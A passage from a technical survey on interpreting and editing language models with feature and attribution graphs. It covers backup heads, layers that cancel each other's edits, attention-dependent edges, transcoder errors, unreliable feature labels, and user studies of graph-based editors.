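Here "effect" means the size of the resulting change in the model's output. A backup head has little effect until the main heads are removed, and then its effect grows sharply. Ranking heads by this growth placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method finds backups for the particular heads removed. Adding the recovered heads to the circuit roughly halved a measure of its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. A graph editor could run this search for each proposed deletion and show the user what else to remove.

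Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that the compensating parts already push against the removed signal in the intact network. Their experiments used four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution of parts further along:

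E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement. A negative γ marks a "counterweight". If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.7, the part contributes −0.2 in normal use and 0.5 when the core signal is neutral. It seems to come to the rescue, although its rule hasn't changed.

Of 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The weights also partly predicted the size of the slope, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The two accounts may be compatible, since a part with own = 0.7 and γ = −0.7 contributes nothing in the intact network, as a dormant backup would. If the rule holds more widely, users could see from a graph that included such opposing links where to expect compensation before they delete anything. So far the evidence comes from one true-or-false task, with parts chosen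 because their output words concerned truth or falsity, and from the GPT-2 name task, where seven of the ten heads tested followed the rule.

Compact backups don't turn up everywhere. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits for animacy from the graphs of four models, ran the same search on the remaining edges, and found almost nothing that could do the task. The search could still have missed a large, diffuse backup. ICLR Blogposts' essay on model editing emphasises this possibility when it compares forgetting in a network to suppression rather than deletion.

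#### Layers that undo each other

The next layer can also weaken a change to a feature. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two contributions partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

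If an edit adds Δ and the next layer responds by adding rΔ, the total change is (1 + r)Δ. Among the strongest directions in a layer's output, r clustered around −1, which cancels the change completely, and around 0.5, which amplifies it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that this may be why researchers sometimes have to raise a feature to ten times its highest natural value to change a model's behaviour. They propose looking for directions that the next layer leaves unchanged and editing along those.

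### Edges that change with the prompt

Some edges in a feature graph exist only because attention connects two token positions on a particular prompt. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the part of an edge that passes through attention as

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t).

The sum runs over the attention heads h. The activations of the source and target features are a_s and a_t, their vectors are v_s and v_t, and the matrices O_h and V_h describe what head h copies. The last factor is how much the target's position p_t attends to the source's position p_s. The vectors and matrices are fixed after training, but the activations and the attention change with every prompt. If the other factors multiply to 10, the edge has a strength of 9 when attention is 0.9 and 0.5 when attention is 0.05.

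*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much circuits vary within one task. The researchers wrote 3,000 versions of the "Mary and John" prompt, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. None of the three models they tested had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they did not divide cleanly by either.

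They recommend showing one representative circuit for each family of prompts. This would suit GPT-2 small, where a user could edit two graphs instead of thousands. It would help less with Gemma, whose circuits for prompts with the same wording were hardly more alike than those for prompts with different wording.

#### Explaining where attention goes

Most attribution graphs hold attention fixed and so, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, leave out any effect of a feature on attention itself. Kamath and colleagues fill part of this gap by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. Apart from constants and errors, a head's score for two positions is

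score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ),

where the aᵢ and vᵢ are the activations and vectors of features at the position that receives information, and the bⱼ and uⱼ are those at the position it comes from. W_QK is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The graph also records how much each head contributes to each edge.

An explanation of why an attention head attends to one position has to include what keeps it away from the others. Suppose a feature for "answer a multiple-choice question" has an activation of 2, a "correct answer" feature on option B has an activation of 3, and their vectors and the head's matrix give a factor of 0.5. Together they add 3 to B's score. If "wrong answer" features give options A and C scores of −1.2 each, B receives about 97% of the attention among the three. Switching off "correct answer" lowers B's score to 0, but B still gets 62% because the other two scores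 remain below zero. Kamath and colleagues can see such negative effects but still have to look for them by hand.

Their method explains several answers that earlier graphs could not. In the question about the end of the Second World War, the attention heads that favoured option B did so because of "correct answer" features on its text, and experiments that changed those features on different options supported this explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is", weakening the "opposite" features made it produce words for "small" instead.

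In these experiments, other heads probably also compensated for the interventions. The researchers had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of the heads to change an answer, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of all the other heads so that it couldn't adjust.

Tracing attention also makes the graph harder to build. With 16 heads in each layer and the option of bypassing them, a signal can take 17⁵ (about 1.4 million) routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder after every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and the graph may be even more specific to its prompt.

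Other researchers replace attention with simpler parts. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that combine round transcoder nodes with triangular nodes for small attention units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes the underlying method, in which each unit reads from one direction and writes to one direction. To see which features determine where a unit attends, researchers remove a feature from the input and measure how much the attention pattern changes. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the features that drive attention without training a substitute model.

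Researchers can also train the network itself to use less attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a sparse version of GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the influence between features. These figures are averages over only ten graphs of simple tasks. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original.

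### What the features leave out

A transcoder misses part of an MLP layer's output, and this remainder, which attribution graphs show as error nodes, can undermine an edit. Suppose a layer writes 10 units in the direction for "Texas", of which the features account for 8 and the remainder for 2. Setting the "Texas" features to zero removes only the 8 units. To remove all 10, the user would have to set the features to −25% of their original activation. This may partly explain why Ameisen and colleagues so often needed negative values. The edit also changes activations in later layers, where the old remainders are no longer the right corrections. SCAN keeps the transcoder's errors out of the model, but leaves untouched any part of the old fact that lies in the remainder.

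The remainder is unevenly spread across inputs. It dominated the graph for a request in scrambled spelling, and in Friedman and Song's experiments its share grew on an edited fact but hardly changed on others. Neither result shows what the remainder consists of. It might contain rarer features that a larger transcoder would find, or computation that doesn't break down into features. In the second case, no amount of extra training would give the user a node to edit.

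Better transcoders have reduced the remainder only a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder divide a fixed number of active features among the layers differently for each token. On 100 prompts, with 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 compared with using a fixed number in every layer. Another of the four designs tested had the worst reconstruction of activations but the second-best replacement score, because its 452 features per token gave influence more paths around the error nodes. A higher score can therefore require a larger graph.

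One of the substitutes in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only the most active neurons and adds a trained linear shortcut from the layer's input to its output. What the shortcut carries no longer counts as error, but the shortcut still has no labelled neurons for a user to edit.

Replacing attention layers with substitutes can leave more of the model's computation unexplained. When Kamath and colleagues tried replacing attention layers as well as MLP layers, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. This was one reason they chose autoencoders on the residual stream.

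### Labels that don't fit

Even when a node accurately describes part of the computation, its name may mislead someone editing the node. People chose the names in Geva and colleagues' study of neurons, while *LARQL* takes them from outside databases and decoded words. Names can also be generated by a language model given passages that activate the feature.

Such descriptions can fail often. Patrawala and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues in which a language model compared the descriptions of active features with the text that had activated them. The model rated more than half of the features as "Irrelevant" or "Only vaguely related" to that text. This rate depends on the language model's judgement, and it may be lower among the influential features that a pruned graph displays. But a user who picks an active feature by its description alone has good reason to check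 it first.

As one possible explanation, Patrawala and colleagues hypothesize that a layer may write several candidate meanings and the next layer may remove the wrong ones. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", the first layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to choose among them. A feature read between the two layers would then be active for a meaning that the network was about to discard. They add that a cross-layer transcoder could in principle represent both the candidate and its removal.

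A description can also be accurate about a part's output but wrong about its role. Ahmad and colleagues chose neurons and other directions whose output favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsehood. Some had no effect on the model's verdict, and others worked against it. One such neuron in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the model's total margin for the right verdicts by 5.7, compared with a total of 18.8 for the whole model. Someone who weakened this neuron based on the words it affects, hoping to reduce the model's confidence in its verdict, might increase it instead.

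The safest remedy is to test a feature's name before relying on it, by checking the name on new text and then changing the feature to see whether the output shifts as the name implies. Automatic labels may also work better on narrower objects, such as the signals that direct attention. Franco and colleagues labelled these signals in their circuits and report that a large share had reliable, readable explanations.

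#### Features that split and merge

The nodes of a feature graph also depend on how many features the researchers give the transcoder. Suppose a small transcoder has one feature for "capital" and one for each of 200 countries. On a prompt about the capital of France, two features are active. A larger transcoder has room for "capital of France", "capital of Italy" and so on, so it needs only one active feature for the same prompt. Since training penalises active features, it tends to favour these combined features. The general "capital" feature then splits into 200 specific ones, each merging two ideas that the small transcoder represented separately.

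The change affects which edits are easy to make. With the small transcoder, a user could weaken the idea of a capital everywhere by changing one node, but couldn't easily single out France. The large one would let the user single out France, but they would have to find 200 nodes to change the general idea. Neither graph is wrong, and both might reconstruct the layer equally well.

The narrow "during" features that Ameisen and colleagues found are a real example of such splitting. Grouping related features into supernodes recombines them for one prompt. A lasting edit would also have to include the related features that are inactive on that prompt, which don't appear in its graph. A user could collect these by drawing graphs for many prompts about capitals, but the feature for any country missing from those prompts would remain unedited.

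## Do people inspect and edit better with a graph?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people edit a neural network better with a graph than without one. Two user studies cover parts of the question, though neither involved editing a network. In one, students correctly answered questions about a language model's circuits but found the full circuit graph overwhelming. In the other, students changed ordinary knowledge graphs faster by typing than by clicking.

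### Graphs or sentences?

The obvious alternative to a graph is a module that describes the network's state in plain English. Carvalho and colleagues conjectured two reasons to prefer graphs. The first is that natural language lacks the explicit restrictions that make an interpretation clear. The second is that a module that wrote good descriptions would have to be almost as complex as the language model, so someone would have to inspect the module too.

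"Paris governs France" could mean that Paris is the capital, that parliament sits there, or that the rest of the country has little say. A fact triple has one slot for the relation, so a program that draws the graph has to choose one of these meanings. With this restriction, the statement is definite, though it can still be wrong, as the labels in *LARQL* show.

Carvalho and colleagues thought sentences might still suit some parts of a network, perhaps with the help of smaller transformers.

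### Written explanations beside the graph

ELIA is a web application that analyses a language model and explains the results in words. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tested it on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of them novice or intermediate users of language models. Each student spent about an hour on three pages:

- A heatmap of how strongly each token of the prompt influenced each token of the output.
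- A three-dimensional map that places the prompt near others of the same type, such as questions about capitals.
- A circuit graph made from transcoder features, with a "Subnetwork Explorer" that shows only the connections of one chosen feature.

The students then answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the explanations narrowed the gap between beginners and experts. But every student saw the explanations, so we don't know how well they would have done without them, and the questions may have been easy. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not significant (p = 0.23). But with only 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for experts.

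Students rated the map and circuit pages above the heatmap page (p = 0.006), and in interviews they praised the map and the Subnetwork Explorer as very clear. The main circuit graph, however, showed too much at once. Students often turned to the person running the session for context, and they suggested adding summaries, tooltips and a level of detail that adapts to the user. These findings favour small graphs that a person can explore, ideally with some guidance.

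ELIA also bears on the conjecture about complexity. It uses a model with 72 billion weights to write explanations of a model with 7 billion, though a smaller explainer might have been enough. The same 72-billion-weight model also wrote the labels on the graph's nodes. If people don't name the features, a readable graph can need a large language model as much as a written explanation does.

### Clicking or typing

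People can look at a graph and edit it by describing the changes in words. *Natural Language Interaction for Editing Visual Knowledge Graphs* (Shahriari, Ragan and Ruiz, 2025) compared three ways of editing. The graphs contained ordinary data and did not represent a neural network, so edits did not have to be converted into weight changes.

Participants saw a photograph beside a graph of the objects in it and edited the graph to match the photograph. The analysis includes 76 of the 89 students who took part. Of these, 25 clicked on nodes and chose from menus, 25 typed commands such as "Rename X to Y", and 26 could type anything, including a description of the whole scene. GPT-3.5 Turbo converted the text from both typing groups into changes to the graph. Everyone completed 24 trials, on graphs that had a few errors, had many errors or started empty. The largest graph had eight nodes.

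The table gives the differences between groups as Cohen's d, which measures a gap in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Changes per unit of time | Changes per action |
|---|---|---|
| Free text over clicking | 2.31 | 5.48 |
| Commands over clicking | 1.41 | 3.33 |
| Free text over commands | 0.90 | 2.15 |

These are very large effects, but the design exaggerates them. One typed message could contain many changes, while the menus allowed only one at a time, and Shahriari and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the advantage of free text. They also subtracted the time participants spent waiting for the language model, an average of 2.43 seconds. The measure also counts incorrect changes. Participants could choose how much detail to add, so someone who described more of the photograph in the same time scored higher.

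The advantage of free text also depended on the task. Free text did best when the graph started empty, but it was not significantly faster than commands on the larger graphs with errors to correct. Even in the free-text group, about half of the messages were commands, especially for corrections. This fits the conjecture about restrictions rather well, because people who could write freely often chose a restricted form to make a precise correction.

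All three groups could see the graph, with the latest change highlighted in red, so a person who typed a sentence could check how the program had interpreted it. Because every group saw the graph, the experiment compared ways of editing a graph and cannot show what people would have done without one.

Entering edits faster would save little time in some tools for editing neural networks. In HNI, the concept-graph method for image classifiers, for example, retraining takes far longer than editing the graph.

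### An editor without a concept graph

KnowledgeDebugger lets users inspect and edit a model's knowledge without a graph of facts or concepts. Benz and colleagues built it on EasyEdit, a library of methods for editing knowledge. Users can pick from seven of these methods without writing code, drag the edits into a queue, switch each one on or off, and save the setup to a file that someone else can load. They can also search the model's neurons by the words each one promotes.

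For every layer, the tool lists the ten highest-ranked tokens and the rank of the new answer. It also reports perplexity on a small set of texts, the size of the weight change, and the denominator in ROME's formula.

Benz and colleagues demonstrate these readings with three false facts, each inserted into GPT-2 XL with ROME:

- Sri Lanka lies to the south of Australia.
- The capital of Germany is Paris.
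- China is on the continent of Antarctica.

The first two edits gave normal readings. The third multiplied the model's perplexity by 50, so a single edit had badly damaged its ability to predict text. Earlier studies had found that ROME can do this when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, as "China" was here. ROME divides by (C⁻¹k_new)ᵀk_new, so a denominator close to zero produces an enormous change to the weights. Here, both the denominator and the size of the change were about a thousand times outside their normal range. The tool includes a corrected version of ROME that avoids the problem.

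In a graph of facts, each of the three edits would appear as one edge leading to a new node, so a user would have no warning that the edit about China was the ruinous one. KnowledgeDebugger provides that warning but doesn't show which other facts about China depend on its location. An interface could easily display both the warning and the dependent facts.

The tool also lets people quickly check whether a finding holds when the prompt is reworded. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, causal tracing pointed to layer 16 with one prompt, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. Someone who tried only one prompt would have been confident, and probably wrong, about where the fact is stored. Benz and colleagues intend the tool for exploring single cases before larger experiments. They report no user study, so it is unknown whether people make better edits with it.

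### How long does one graph take to read?

Attribution graphs take much more effort to read. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use without a good interface, and their own interface takes some time to master. They write that when the method works, a trained user can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that understanding with interventions can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the effort at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

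These time estimates are researchers' impressions of their own work, and nobody seems to have timed a group of readers. They also cover only the successes, about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. If the failures took as long, each useful graph would take four to eight hours. By comparison, a user of ROME only has to enter a subject, a prompt and a new answer.

People spend most of their reading time naming features and grouping them into supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gave this job to GPT-5 mini. The model describes each feature from five passages that activate it, proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest, and merges or drops groups in a final pass. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

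They compared the program's groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read the description of a group and tried to pick out the one feature, among ten, that belonged to it. The model was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. In a similar test with passages of text, it was right about 82% of the time for both. In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the program found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas.

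On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the mechanism. The program uses only the features' descriptions, while a person reading the graph would also use the edges between features and each feature's layer and position. Since the judges were language models, the scores don't show whether people understand the automatic groups as well as the human-made ones.

### When a plausible graph is wrong

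A tidy diagram with sensible labels is easy to believe. In ELIA's study, students rated the pages partly on how plausible they seemed, but the study did not test whether they would notice a false explanation.

ELIA checks its explanations automatically and verified 297 of 308 claims on the circuit pages. But the check compares the text with the data behind the graph, so if the graph misdescribes the network, an explanation can pass and still be wrong. For less definite claims, the check relies on the same language model that wrote them to judge them. In one explanation of the prompt "The capital of France is", the model wrote that high activations suggested strong confidence in the answer. The check accepted this because late layers generally combine information, which, unlike the probability that the network gave to "Paris", is not evidence of confidence.

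Good scores also offer limited protection against misleading labels. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that automatic scores of this kind can be similar for a trained network and one with random weights, so a label can fit its examples well even when the network has learned nothing.

Birardi and Paulo therefore test groups of features by using them. Their program runs each feature on a few related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and groups features by how they respond. They then took questions about the capitals of 49 other states and tried to change each answer to "Austin", by suppressing the features for the original state and turning on those for Texas:

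- With Texas features that the program had grouped, the answer changed in 40 of the 49 cases.
- With Texas features that people had grouped, it changed in 38.
- With equally many random features, it never changed.
- With the features that had the most influence in the graph, whatever their meaning, it changed in at most 6.

This is good evidence that meaningful labels help in choosing what to change, and that influence alone is a poor guide. The success rates are optimistic, because a case counted as a success if any of several combinations of features worked. The method redirected 73% of answers across all pairs of states, but only 19% on questions about painters' first names. Someone who had seen only the graphs for state capitals would therefore overestimate how well an edit to the graph for a painting would work.

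Lindsey and colleagues treat graphs as hypotheses to test, and describe their published diagrams as subjective simplifications. To encourage the same caution, a graph editor could have the user predict a change's effect on a few prompts, then run them and show which predictions failed before applying the change.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether a graph helps, researchers would need to compare similar people making the same edits with and without one. Twenty-two students edited HNI's graphs, but no comparison group worked without a graph. SHIFT's test measured how well a classifier performed after people had judged its features, but not how much the display had helped them.

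A fair experiment could ask three groups to correct the same list of wrong answers from a language model. One group would get a plain form for ROME. Another would get the same form plus a graph of the facts around each subject. The third would get the form plus those facts as a list of sentences. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the information in it, and would also test Carvalho and colleagues' conjecture about clarity. Every edit would use the same method, so that any difference came from what people chose to change.

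The researchers would record how long each correction took, as well as its efficacy, generalisation and locality. Before each correction, they would also ask participants to predict which other answers would change. They would need about 64 people in each of two groups, several times as many as in ELIA's whole study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups.

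The graph would be most likely to help with edits that require changes to other facts, like those in RippleEdits, because people using a plain form would have to think of those changes unprompted.
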